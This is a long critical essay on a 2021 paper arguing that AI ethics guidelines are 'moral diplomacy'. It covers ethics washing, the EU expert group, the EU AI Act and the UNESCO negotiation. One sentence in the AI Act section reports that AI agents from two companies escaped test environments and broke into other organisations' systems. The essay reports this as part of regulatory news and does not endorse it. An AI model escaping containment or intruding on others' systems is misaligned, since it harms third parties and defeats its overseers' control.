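# "The Emperor is Naked": Vică, Voinea and Uszkai on AI ethics guidelines as moral diplomacy

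## What was the paper responding to, and what does it find wrong with AI ethics guidelines?

*The emperor is naked* (2021) is an article on the ethics of artificial intelligence by three Romanian philosophers, Constantin Vică of the University of Bucharest, and Cristina Voinea and Radu Uszkai of the Bucharest University of Economic Studies. It appeared in the journal *Információs Társadalom* ("Information Society") with the subtitle "Moral diplomacies and the ethics of AI". The Romanian Ministry of Education and Research funded the work through a grant for a project on collective moral responsibility. Vică, Voinea and Uszkai argue that the contest over AI ethics is really political. They say that companies, states and international organisations use moral language to advance their economic and political interests, a practice they call moral diplomacy, and that the resulting documents signal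 allegiance to certain values without bringing anyone closer to realising them. Their evidence about states comes from UNESCO's 2021 negotiations on AI ethics, in which one of them took part. The paper begins with a review of objections to AI ethics guidelines, most of which other critics had already made.

### The guidelines

AI ethics guidelines are non-binding documents in which companies, governments or other bodies state principles for developing and using AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 of them, 88% of which had come out after 2016. No principle appears in all 84, but five appear in more than half: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy.

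Vică and colleagues mention several guidelines by name. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, adopted its Recommendation on AI in May 2019. In April 2019 the European Commission presented the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which a group of outside experts wrote for it. Google published its AI principles in 2018. The IEEE, an engineers' association that also sets technical standards, produced *Ethically Aligned Design*. These documents differ widely, including in length. The ethicist Thilo Hagendorff, in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020), counted 882 words in Google's principles and more than 100,000 in the IEEE's text.

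Vică and colleagues say that private companies issue most AI ethics guidelines, followed by government agencies and then academic institutions. They cite two online inventories for this ranking. The survey by Jobin and colleagues, which they cite for the total number of guidelines, has the same order but a much narrower lead, with 19 documents from companies, 18 from government agencies and nine from academic and research institutions. Companies account for less than a quarter of the total. If we add industry alliances to the companies, and intergovernmental bodies to the government agencies, the public side leads 26 to 23. This correction fits their argument that states practise moral diplomacy as eagerly as firms do.

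### Principles without instructions

The oldest complaint about the guidelines is vagueness. Most are principle-based, meaning that their drafters name general standards such as fairness but give no rules for applying them to cases. A developer told that a credit-scoring model should be fair still has to work out what fairness requires. Vică and colleagues take this description from the data ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, and the complaint that such documents do not guide action from Hagendorff and Mihály Héder, a philosopher of technology in Budapest. They also call the principle-based approach deontological, or based on duties. This seems hasty, since two of the common principles, avoiding harm and doing good, concern outcomes.

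The survey by Jobin and colleagues confirms the vagueness. Transparency is the most common principle, appearing in 73 documents, but the issuers disagree about what to disclose. Some want the source code, while others want the uses of data, the limitations of the system or the investments behind it.

Héder (2020), in *A criticism of AI ethics guidelines*, published in the same journal a year earlier, offers an explanation for why so many committees produce such abstract texts. When American engineers drew up a safety code for steam boilers in the 1880s, they could state the maximum pressure in pounds per square inch. Committees drafting AI guidelines have no such number. They address developers, who then decide which choices to hand over to the system, so the committees are two steps removed from the behaviour they want to influence. Héder also proposes a way to test whether guidance is specific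 to AI, which is to replace "AI systems" with "water boilers" and see whether the sentence still makes sense. The EU guidelines' requirement that AI systems neither cause nor exacerbate harm makes just as much sense for boilers, as does the OECD's requirement that AI systems be robust, secure and safe. The main concerns Héder finds specific to AI are human oversight and the explainability of decisions.

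Héder assumes for the sake of argument that a guideline's readers sincerely want to do the right thing, and finds that even willing developers get little help. Héder still thinks the guidelines are worth pursuing.

Vică and colleagues report that 79% of tech workers would like more practical instructions on ethical problems, as evidence that practitioners feel the lack of such guidance. They cite Miller and Coldicutt's *People, Power and Technology* (2019), a report for the British think tank Doteveryone, for which the polling firm Ipsos MORI surveyed 1,010 UK tech workers online in February and March 2019. The survey found that 78% wanted practical methods, workshops and resources. The 79% figure comes from another question, about whether it is important to consider the consequences for people and society when designing new technologies. This small error doesn't undermine the point, but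 the survey is weaker support than "tech workers" suggests, because all the respondents were in the UK and only some worked in AI.

Vică and colleagues do not discuss one reply to the vagueness objection, which is that abstract principles can be a starting point. *Ethics as a service* (2021) concedes that many tools for turning AI principles into practice diagnose problems without prescribing remedies, and that they encourage box-ticking. But it points to medical and research ethics, where practitioners did learn to apply abstract principles and protected people by doing so. Morley, Floridi and colleagues, whom Vică and colleagues cite on other matters, had taken a step towards applying AI principles in *From What to How* (2019). They agreed that the debate had focused on the "what" of AI ethics at the expense of the "how", and sorted the available tools by the stage of machine-learning development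 at which a developer could use them.

A second objection concerns how far the medical precedent applies to AI. Doctors share a training and a recognisable set of duties to patients, whereas AI developers come from many disciplines and build systems for anything from hospitals to armies, so their obligations differ too. Vică and colleagues credit this point to Alexander Filipović, Christopher Koska and Claudia Paganini, and they follow Mittelstadt in complaining that guidelines treat developers as if they had a single expertise. I think this is a stronger objection than vagueness alone, because better drafting of one general document would not remove it. It does leave room for separate guidance in each field, which could draw on the duties that already exist there.

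### Nothing to enforce them

A company that breaks its own guidelines faces no penalty, and outsiders would often struggle to notice the breach. Vică and colleagues cite Hagendorff, Travis LaCroix and Aydin Mohseni for this. Hagendorff allows that some sanctions exist, such as loss of reputation or restrictions on professional membership, but considers them weak. Hagendorff answers "No, most often not" to the question of whether guidelines actually affect decisions in the field, based on a mainly theoretical treatment.

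The workers in the British survey had similar doubts. Miller and Coldicutt report that only 2% saw a voluntary commitment as the most effective way to prevent harm. Government regulation was the most popular choice overall, but people working in AI put company policies first.

In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) describes a conference panel that included a member of the ethics team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. DeepMind had obtained the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. The team member repeatedly stressed how ethically the company was acting and blamed the British government for the data sharing. This is a single anecdote from a critic, but it shows how a company can keep calling itself ethical after a legal failure, as long as it alone decides what "ethical" means.

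### Who writes them, and what they leave out

Vică and colleagues next object that the drafters are unrepresentative. They report from Hagendorff's study of 22 guidelines that "the ratio of female to male authors is 31.3%". Hagendorff could count authors for only eleven of the documents, and found 55 women and 77 men, so 41.7% were women. He gets the lower figure by excluding four reports from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation deliberately led by women, which leaves 30 women and 66 men across seven documents. So 31.3% is the share of women among the remaining authors, and the ratio of women to men would be about 45%. Hagendorff's published wording makes the mistake easy, but an earlier version, Hagendorff (2019), correctly describes the figure as the proportion of women.

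Vică and colleagues make a second, more important slip when they write that male-dominated reports ignore welfare, fairness and ecological concerns. Hagendorff does find care, welfare and ecology missing, but places fairness with accountability and privacy, among the topics typical of a "male way" of thinking about ethics. Fairness appears in 18 of the 22 guidelines. The inference from the authors' sex to the documents' content is fragile anyway, because so few documents name their authors.

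The geographical complaint is better supported. Jobin and colleagues traced 20 of the 84 documents they reviewed to the United States and 14 to the United Kingdom. African and South American countries had no documents of their own and were represented only through international organisations.

The last of these objections, for which Vică and colleagues cite Karen Yeung, Andrew Howes and Ganna Pogrebna, is that guidelines deal with the design of systems and mostly ignore the business decisions, revenue models and political choices that shape that design. Daniel Greene, Anna Lauren Hoffmann and Luke Stark studied seven public statements of principle and, according to EngageMedia's summary, found that they shared an assumption that ethical design is a matter for experts and everyone else is merely a stakeholder. Vică and colleagues also draw on Greene, Hoffmann and Stark to criticize guidelines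 for technological determinism, the idea that people can only react to AI and cannot shape it.

The British survey gives some support to the point about business. Tech workers most often named pressure for revenue and growth as the main thing that keeps them from thinking about the effects of their products. Miller and Coldicutt found this answer more common in AI (23%) than in the industry as a whole (15%). If the workers are right, a checklist for engineers doesn't remove the main obstacle. This criticism was familiar by 2021. *The contestation of tech ethics*, for instance, describes the field as vague, toothless and too concerned with individual engineers.

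### Ethics washing

Vică and colleagues think that more careful deliberation could in principle fix the vagueness and the lack of diversity. They worry more about motive, because guidelines can serve as ethics washing, which means professing ethical standards to avoid regulation or reassure the public without acting on them. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", which means claiming environmental virtues that a product or company lacks.

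Vică and colleagues rely most on the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that wrote the EU guidelines. In slides for the European Parliament in March 2019, Metzinger (2019) defined ethics washing as organising ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation, and said the group had 52 experts, including 23 from companies and "only 4 philosophers". A few weeks later he attacked the finished guidelines in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. Vică and colleagues quote his description of them as "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", which appears in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's excerpts from the article. They leave out his remark, also in the excerpts, that the text was a compromise he was not proud of but was nevertheless the best in the world on its subject.

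*No red lines*, by the journalists Klöver and Fanta, gives the most detailed account of what happened inside the group. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their list included the scoring of citizens and research on autonomous weapons. According to Metzinger, industry representatives then pressed for the term to be removed, and the final version uses "concerns" and "tensions" instead. Another member, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also blamed industry. Counting lobby associations, industry held 26 of the 52 seats.

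Industry did not make every cut, however. A passage on long-term risks was removed after two members from the ethics side, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw over it. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 for fear of not finishing the guidelines in time. This is evidence that work on ethics delayed work on regulation, though a crowded timetable would explain the delay as well as a deliberate attempt to stall would. The guidelines did not stop legislation either, and in 2020 Héder was already describing them as expected input to an EU law on AI.

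Besides expert groups, Vică and colleagues list two other forms of ethics washing. The first, which they take from the legal scholar Elettra Bietti, is companies hiring in-house philosophers who have little or no influence on design or business. The second is large technology firms funding academic work on responsible AI, which draws attention away from their business practices. Metzinger had also made the second complaint, telling Times Higher Education (2019) that companies paid for research to create an illusion of action. But Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns that the backlash against ethics washing has led people to trivialise moral philosophy.

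Vică and colleagues say that Metzinger first used the term "ethics washing" in 2019, but their own bibliography lists a 2018 chapter by Wagner with "ethics-washing" in its subtitle. Wagner credits a talk that Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. Metzinger did make the idea prominent. *Digital ethicswashing* (Schultz, Conti and Seele, 2024) dates its rise as an issue particularly to his criticism. Vică and colleagues' bibliography also misdates his article to 4 August 2019. The mathematician Olle Häggström recommended it on 9 April in a blog post on the EU guidelines (2019), so someone probably read the German date 8.4. (8 April) in the American order.

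Vică and colleagues reject "ethics washing" as the best description because the term implies that avoiding state regulation is bad in itself and leaves open whether governments would do better. But Wagner had already written that governments as well as companies treat ethics as an easy alternative to regulation, and Klöver and Fanta report Metzinger saying much the same of politicians. Metzinger later described a commercial motive on the public side too. In a 2021 interview with Forschung & Lehre, he called the basic European idea exactly right and said that trustworthiness could become Europe's selling point if buyers cannot trust American and Chinese technology on ethical grounds.

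## What do the authors mean by moral diplomacy, and does their argument hold?

Vică and colleagues object that the term "ethics washing" takes the merits of state regulation for granted. That is true of some uses of the term, but a critic can condemn a company for ethics washing without holding any view about governments, since deceiving the public is wrong whoever would otherwise have made the rules. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, examined 15 publications that define ethics washing, including *The emperor is naked*, and found that all of them fit one pattern, in which an organisation signals a commitment to ethics that its intentions or behaviour don't match. This pattern need not involve regulation, and it applies to ministries as well as companies, so Vică and colleagues could have kept the old term and applied it to states. The term "moral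 diplomacy" is useful only if it identifies something further, and the obvious candidate is negotiation.

### One term, three meanings

In their introduction, Vică and colleagues define moral diplomacy as "the strategy of using the language of morality" to protect and promote forms of technology that serve economic and political interests. They name international organisations, states and industry as using this strategy. When they repeat the definition three pages later, they leave out states, although the case study that follows is mainly about states.

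The case study opens by using "moral diplomacies" in a different sense, to mean "the widespread arrangements of negotiating and gaining consensus" on moral guidelines for AI, and gives the OECD, EU and UNESCO texts as examples. In the conclusion, the term changes meaning again, to a way for companies, states and international organisations to raise their status through moral talk. This is moral grandstanding, a concept Vică and colleagues take from the philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke.

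The three meanings often don't apply together. A company that writes its own principles may be pursuing a strategy, but it hasn't negotiated with anyone. Delegates who negotiate guidelines in good faith take part in an arrangement but have no hidden strategy. A government that quietly gets a clause deleted serves its interests without impressing anyone.

Moral diplomacy as an arrangement and moral diplomacy as a strategy also need different evidence. A researcher can show that an arrangement exists using only the drafts, the rules of procedure and the records of meetings. Those documents don't show why anyone took part, so a strategy is harder to establish. The researcher has to show that an actor's moral position follows its interests, and the best cases are those where its interests conflict with the principles it professes, such as a government that defends privacy in international talks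 while buying facial recognition for its own police. Written instructions to delegates would be better evidence still, but governments seldom publish them.

On Tosi and Warmke's account, grandstanders use moral talk to get others to think well of them morally, though they may also believe what they say. Showing that a government is grandstanding therefore requires evidence that it wants this approval. Proof that its statement was either empty or sincere would not settle the question.

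Voinea and Uszkai had already applied the idea to business in *Do Companies Engage in Moral Grandstanding?* (2020). They argue that if companies are moral agents, even in a loose sense, then companies can grandstand too, and they treat greenwashing and ethics washing as two of the most compelling cases. They suggest that companies want to look good to job applicants as well as customers, because a company with a moral image can pick better employees, who may work more productively for lower wages. An economist could test this by comparing pay and recruitment across firms.

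In the 2021 paper, Vică and colleagues repeat the point about hiring, with Google as the example, and extend grandstanding to states. They argue that politicians in rich democracies show voters that they care about responsible AI, while others advertise their opposition to Western democracies and Western morality. They do not ask whether a state can want admiration, although Voinea and Uszkai had made their claim about companies depend on a similar condition. A bigger difficulty is that, without independent evidence of motive, these two motives can explain almost any position a delegation might take. Support for a strong text can be explained as playing to voters at home, and resistance as defying the West.

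### The comparison with Woodrow Wilson

The phrase "moral diplomacy" comes from American foreign policy. Vică and colleagues describe the moral diplomacy of Woodrow Wilson, US president from 1913 to 1921, as a tool for fighting back against governments hostile to American interests. They say today's moral diplomacies also advance political and economic interests, and that they cut off discussion of who holds power. They cite no historian for the comparison.

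Historians mostly use the phrase for Wilson's policy towards Latin America, under which the United States would support only governments it considered legitimate. The main test was Mexico, where General Victoriano Huerta seized power in February 1913 in a coup that ended with the murder of the elected president, Francisco Madero. Britain recognised the new government, but Wilson refused, and in April 1914 he sent American forces to occupy the port of Veracruz. The description in "The Emperor is Naked" fits Huerta badly, because many American investors in Mexico wanted Wilson to recognise him, and Wilson's stated objection was to how Huerta had taken power.

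Haiti fits much better. In an October 1913 speech in Mobile, Alabama, Wilson warned against letting material interest determine foreign policy. Less than two years later, American marines occupied Haiti and American officials took control of its finances.

So the comparison has some force for moral diplomacy as a strategy, but very little for moral diplomacy as an arrangement. Wilson acted for a single government that could withhold recognition and send marines, whereas the delegates at UNESCO had to reach consensus on a non-binding text. Vică and colleagues also do not mention how hard it is to establish motives. Even with Wilson's letters, historians still disagree about how far he acted from principle or interest.

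### Moral bureaucracies and the power to refuse

According to Vică and colleagues, moral diplomacy leads to moral bureaucracy, meaning the offices and committees that interpret and apply the negotiated documents. The documents are written in general terms, so somebody has to decide what they require in a particular case. Their model is the research ethics committee. A principle that researchers must treat participants fairly doesn't settle whether a particular drug trial may pay its volunteers, so a committee reads the trial plan and decides. For this comparison they cite a 2019 article by José Luis Molina and Stephen Borgatti with "moral bureaucracies" in its title.

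Vică and colleagues say that such documents "necessarily" imply moral bureaucracies. This is too strong, because a government can sign a non-binding text and set up nothing. Their model, the research ethics committee, also weakens their earlier complaint that nobody can enforce AI guidelines. A research ethics committee can usually stop a study, so if the guidelines gave rise to similar committees, those committees could enforce them. Whether a moral bureaucracy is a waste of money, as they suspect, or a working safeguard depends on its powers, and they don't explain how to tell which it is.

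Biddle and colleagues do offer one. They borrow a theory of power inside organisations that David Hickson and four co-authors published in 1971, and apply it to corporate ethics offices. On this account an office has power if it meets three conditions, each at least to some degree:

- It helps the organisation to cope with uncertainty, for instance about how regulators or users will react to a product.
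- The organisation could not easily replace it.
- It is central, meaning that its work connects with that of other units and that closing it would quickly disrupt the main business.

An ethics office without power is merely symbolic, however thoughtful its members are. The main example is the external advisory council on AI that Google announced on 26 March 2019 and dissolved nine days later, after criticism of its membership. The members were unpaid outsiders who would have met four times a year, and Google's research teams could have ignored their advice. For less obvious cases, Biddle and colleagues suggest questions an investigator could ask a company, such as whether its ethics office can refuse to approve a project and has ever done so.

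Biddle and colleagues deliberately judge organisations by their behaviour, since outsiders cannot observe intentions. This avoids the problem Vică and colleagues have with motives, but the test is easier to pass than it looks. A company might find its ethics office indispensable because the staff handle bad publicity well. Biddle and colleagues themselves describe an office that properly secures the consent of research subjects while covering up misconduct elsewhere in the organisation. Other offices may have too few staff or give way whenever a deadline is close. An ethics office's power is better treated as a minimum requirement than as proof that a company is serious about ethics.

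Biddle and colleagues expect an ethics office to gain power only under pressure, which can come from the public and the market, from governments, or from people the organisation most needs to keep. This last source of pressure complicates Voinea and Uszkai's point about hiring, because a company that grandstands to attract conscientious engineers ends up employing people who may threaten to leave when it breaks its word. Biddle and colleagues also suggest that a law such as the EU's AI Act could make an ethics office necessary, because a company facing penalties needs someone to help it avoid them. Whether a given code and committee are effective might therefore depend on the country.

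### The catch-22

Vică and colleagues draw their argument together by comparing AI ethics to the predicament in Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22* (1961). In the novel a doctor can ground an airman who is insane, but only if the airman asks, and asking proves that he is sane. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies have used ethics as an instrument, and their self-regulation has failed.
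2. The natural remedy, as with a market failure, is for states and international organisations to step in.
3. But states and international organisations also use ethics as an instrument, as the UNESCO negotiations show.
4. The fight over AI ethics is really a political fight over the forms of power and authority that AI should incorporate.
5. Therefore nobody can solve the problem simply by drafting codes of ethics and setting up moral bureaucracies.

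This isn't quite a catch-22. Heller's airman is stuck because asking to be grounded, his only way out, proves him sane enough to fly. Here there are two self-interested regulators, and one may still be better than the other. Each might also keep the other in check.

How much the argument proves depends on how we read its conclusion. The word "simply" makes step 5 modest, and it follows almost directly from step 4, since few people think that a code of ethics can settle a political conflict. But Vică and colleagues also claim to have shown that states "don't fare too well either" at regulating AI. This claim is much more interesting, and it depends on step 3.

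Step 3 is about motives, and a text written from bad motives can still be effective. A manufacturer may support a strict safety standard because its rivals cannot meet it, and the standard will still protect the public. Similarly, Metzinger hopes that trustworthiness could become Europe's selling point, and a government that sells trustworthy AI has a commercial reason to make sure that it is trustworthy. Vică and colleagues could answer that anyone who uses ethics as an instrument will drop it once it stops serving their interests. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about what governments do after they adopt a text, and in the spring of 2021 UNESCO's member states had not yet adopted theirs.

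Vică, Voinea and Uszkai infer the motives from what delegates said and did. One of them was in the meeting, which helps with the record of what happened but doesn't reveal the instructions delegates brought from their capitals. A delegate who insists that human rights law must take priority would say the same thing whether they believed it, were following orders, or both.

"The Emperor is Naked" draws a broader conclusion than its case supports. UNESCO's Recommendation creates no legal obligations, so governments have little at stake when they bargain over its content or sign it. Their behavior in such talks cannot show how they behave when they write rules backed by fines.

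### A binding law: the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed a binding law, the AI Act, on 21 April 2021, five days before the UNESCO session that the paper analyses, but Vică and colleagues do not mention it. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans some uses of AI, imposes duties on "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan, and has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots.

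By late 2026 only part of the Act applied. In July 2026 the EU amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament had approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The change took effect on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028.

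Vică and colleagues could cite this as strong support for their argument. Lawmakers promise in the amendment's preamble not to reduce the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, yet job applicants screened by an AI system must wait 16 months longer for that protection. Lawmakers also no longer require companies to "ensure" that their staff understand AI, only to take measures that support such understanding. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that talk of simplification and European competitiveness surrounded the change. The Act also does not cover military AI, including the autonomous weapons that Metzinger and Bergmann had wanted to put beyond a red line.

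The official reason for the delay is less cynical, but it supports the authors' argument in another way, because it shows that even a binding text can wait years for the committees that have to interpret it. Companies were supposed to rely on technical standards that spell out what the high-risk rules require. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the Commission asked two European standards bodies for them in May 2023, and the bodies missed the deadline of April 2025 and then a second one in August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026.

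But the Act also contains much that "The Emperor is Naked" would not lead readers to expect. Raposo, who thinks the EU regulates AI too heavily, calls the amendment "more cosmetic than real", because it allowed more time but left the demands on high-risk systems largely in place. Lawmakers also used the amendment to ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists eight earlier prohibitions, in effect since February 2025, including one on social scoring. Metzinger and Bergmann had failed to get social scoring into the EU guidelines as a red line, and the expert group softened its language, but five years later states prohibited the practice by law.

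Enforcement has begun slowly. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments that summer and broken into other organisations' systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, and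 lawyers doubt whether the Act, which exempts research, covers incidents during testing.

On this evidence, the general claim that states do little better than companies is wrong, because no company's guidelines expose it to a fine of 3% of its turnover. The weaker claim that economic interests shape binding law as well as voluntary codes still holds. The postponed high-risk rules are better evidence for it than anything in the UNESCO talks, because the delay harms identifiable people.

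## Does the UNESCO negotiation bear the argument out?

Vică, Voinea and Uszkai chose the UNESCO negotiation as their case because it was unusually open and, they admit, because one of them was there. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, published the draft Recommendation and streamed the intergovernmental meeting, so others can check their account. They analyse only the first session, held on Zoom from 26 to 30 April 2021.

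By then the text was a year old. In March 2020 UNESCO's Director-General appointed 24 independent experts, who wrote a first version in six weeks. A consultation that summer produced more than 50,000 comments, and the experts revised their text into UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Forty-eight member states then sent written comments, which UNESCO staff worked into the April draft.

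The delegates got through only 25 of the 141 paragraphs in April, and left five of those open. Most of the bargaining came between the two sessions, when delegates discussed over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs in a little more than 40 hours, or about eight minutes per amendment, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). They approved the text at the second session in June. The rapporteur, Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia, had reason to stress agreement in an official document, but she names several of the states that lost an argument.

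### The five conditions

Vică and colleagues judge the April session by discourse ethics, Jürgen Habermas's theory that argument under fair conditions is what justifies a norm. They list five conditions and give a verdict on each:

1. Participants use words with the same meanings. This was impossible in practice, because delegates meant different things by "gender equality" and "universal".
2. Nobody rules out a relevant argument. Not met.
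3. Only the strength of an argument counts, whatever the speaker's rhetorical skill. Not met, because some arguments lost to more persuasive speakers.
4. Everyone wants to find the best argument. Not met, and for the authors this is the worst failure. Delegates blocked or supported positions out of political expediency.
5. Nobody is excluded. Met, because everyone present could speak and propose amendments.

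The authors give no example of an argument that delegates ruled out, but UNESCO's rapporteur supplies some. In April all the member states agreed to a proposal by the chair, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, to discuss only amendments that met certain criteria. The first was that an amendment be "of high importance for the countries". So a proposal got a hearing partly because a government cared about it, whatever its merits. Al Mulla later declined to open discussion of one Iranian amendment because it had missed the deadline, and of several Russian ones because they were new. These are breaches of the second condition, although any meeting with 300 amendments and a closing date needs some such rule.

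The verdict on the fifth condition is too generous. About 300 participants represented 102 member states, out of 193 according to IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021), and the United States attended only as an observer. Habermas's principle also concerns everyone a norm affects, and most of the people whom AI systems score or watch took no part in the call. Some of them could give their views in the 2020 consultation, but they could not vote.

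A bigger problem with the standard is that Habermas describes its conditions as ideals that people presuppose when they argue but seldom meet. To show that states do badly, "The Emperor is Naked" would need to compare the meeting with some other body that drafts AI guidelines, such as the EU's expert group. Habermas also accepts, in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), that fair bargaining is legitimate where interests conflict and no shared reason settles the matter. To support its complaint that "deliberation becomes bartering", the paper therefore also needs to show that the bargaining was unfair or took the place of an argument that could have settled the question.

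The record is mixed. Geingos often writes that delegates rejected a proposal "by consensus" even when its sponsor asked her to note its concern, which suggests that the sponsor was outnumbered rather than persuaded. But she usually gives the majority's reasons too. When Iran wanted to mention the UN Charter in various paragraphs, for instance, most delegates replied that "international law" already includes it. Iran kept asking, and the delegates put a line about the Charter in the preamble.

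### Human rights law or ethics

Vică and colleagues report that on 28 April, delegates split over where the Recommendation's norms should come from. Some insisted that human rights law was the only universal source. Others wanted ethics to cover the areas that human rights law cannot reach, and their opponents called this ethics washing. One ethicist wrote in the chat that ethics seemed to be outside the scope of the discussion. The authors conclude that the debate served to conceal political interests.

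There was also a principled case for putting the law first. Global Partners Digital (GPD), a London organisation that works on human rights and digital policy, made it on the last day of the session, in *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (April 2021). GPD argued that human rights law already deals with most of the harms AI causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and has a worldwide standing that no ethical framework could match. It said a separate ethical approach would imply the law is inadequate and would let governments adopt weaker standards, which GPD thought some of them wanted to do.

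GPD shared Vică and colleagues' suspicion of motives, but it feared that ethics would weaken the law, whereas they fear that law will crowd out ethics. A delegate who shared GPD's view was looking for the best argument after all.

The human rights side largely won. In the preamble to the first draft, ethics comes first among the foundations of AI norms. In UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which delegates approved in June, legal frameworks come first, human rights second and ethics third. The first draft also states that ethical values can "powerfully shape" policies and legal norms, whereas in the June text they only "help develop and implement" them. Some of these edits may date from early 2021, when UNESCO staff were working through the written comments. According to UNESCO's rapporteur, some states wanted ethics to supplement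 the law but not shape it, and many others objected that this wording would change the meaning completely.

Vică and colleagues write that delegates spent almost a whole day rejecting an amendment on international law, and that international law became less prominent as a result. That may be true of the amendment but not of the finished text, in which GPD found more references to international law than before. In its second assessment, *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI: our thoughts on the final text* (August 2021), GPD judged that ethics now mostly supplemented human rights instead of replacing them. It still objected to undefined terms such as "ethical values" and "just" societies, and wanted human oversight wherever an AI decision could have legal effects, not only in matters of life and death.

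But this victory also kept a new right out of the text, and here the authors have a point. In the first draft, people have "the right to be aware" that an algorithm is behind a decision. Some states wanted to keep strictly to the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which dates from 1948 and contains no right concerning algorithms. Delegates therefore agreed to drop the language of rights here, and in the adopted text people "should be fully informed" instead.

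### Paragraph 11

Paragraph 11 deals with conflicts between the Recommendation's own values. Vică and colleagues call it "the biggest bone of contention" and say the debate took nearly a whole day, partly because "trade-off" means different things in different fields. They quote the draft wording but not the adopted wording that replaced it, which appears in UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

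| | April 2021 draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| The conflict | "there are inevitable trade-offs among them" | "there may be tensions between these values and principles" |
| What to do | make "complex choices" about which value comes first in the context | make "a contextual assessment" that takes account of proportionality |
| The limit | do not compromise other values, especially human rights | any limit on human rights needs a lawful basis and must be reasonable, necessary and proportionate |

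The April sentence contradicts itself. The drafters called trade-offs between values inevitable but also forbade compromising any value, and a trade-off means giving up some of one value for another. If a city's police wanted to use facial recognition in railway stations, the April wording would require them to choose between security and privacy without compromising either. Under the adopted wording, they would need a law authorising the cameras and would have to show that the cameras are necessary and the intrusion is proportionate to the aim. Courts already apply tests like these to restrictions on privacy and free speech. The change is mainly a useful clarification.

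The text did lose something, because "there may be tensions" is a weaker statement than "there are inevitable trade-offs", and a reader could conclude that good management makes the conflicts disappear. Where no human right is at stake, for instance when a more accurate system uses more energy, the paragraph offers little beyond proportionality and advice to consult widely. The word "trade-off" also disappeared from paragraph 38, on transparency, which suggests that delegates disliked the idea itself.

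Geingos does not list paragraph 11 among those left open after April, so delegates apparently settled it in the week when, according to Vică and colleagues, the dispute "almost blocked any advance". They may well have haggled over it. The authors warn that compromise can "totally reduce" the normative power of guidelines, but here it produced a rule that is easier to apply.

### What the negotiators took out and what they kept

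Vică and colleagues write that "diplomatic games" have eliminated, or could eliminate, almost everything ethically "revolutionary" in such a document. A surviving clause cannot disprove a claim about what could happen, so the fair test is what the negotiation did eliminate.

The negotiations did remove some bold content. The first draft names sexual orientation and gender identity in three lists of characteristics that should make no difference to a person's dignity or treatment. Delegates disputed the lists in April, gave them to a working group and finally approved a version that names neither, though it ends with "any other grounds". In the preamble, the experts had wanted to ensure that AI strategies were not "guided only by national and commercial interests and economic competition". In the June text, the aim is that national strategies "are guided by ethical principles". This edit fits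 the authors' thesis better than anything they cite, because the governments approved a text that replaced a reference to their interests with a reference to ethics.

In other places delegates reached agreement by removing disputed wording. They argued over whether AI systems are technological or socio-technological, then cut the adjective, so paragraph 2 now describes AI systems as "systems".

Russia asked for the words "on a voluntary basis" in the clause that recommends the text to member states, and got them. The addition had no legal effect, since the text was already non-binding. But delegates then treated it as a reason not to weaken the next clause, on the role of business, too much. In effect, they bartered one concession for another. The business clause is still softer than in the first draft, where states were to "ensure assumption of responsibilities" by companies. Now states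 "engage" companies so that they play "their respective roles".

Russia and Iran failed to get most of what they asked for, however. UNESCO's rapporteur records that delegates refused to:

- delete a reference to the precedence of human rights, as both countries wanted;
- make open data subject to domestic legislation, also at the request of both, because delegates had agreed not to weaken the text;
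- replace the term "gender diversity", to which Russia objected.

The protection of whistle-blowers, which does not appear in the corresponding paragraph of the first draft, stayed in although both countries recorded concerns about it. Iran, then under heavy American sanctions, also pressed repeatedly for a reference to "unilateral coercive measures", meaning sanctions. This is the clearest case in the record of a state's moral position following its interests, but Iran got only the words "including through multilateralism" in the preamble. The negotiation is good evidence that governments bring their interests to talks about ethics, but much weaker evidence that those interests decide the outcome.

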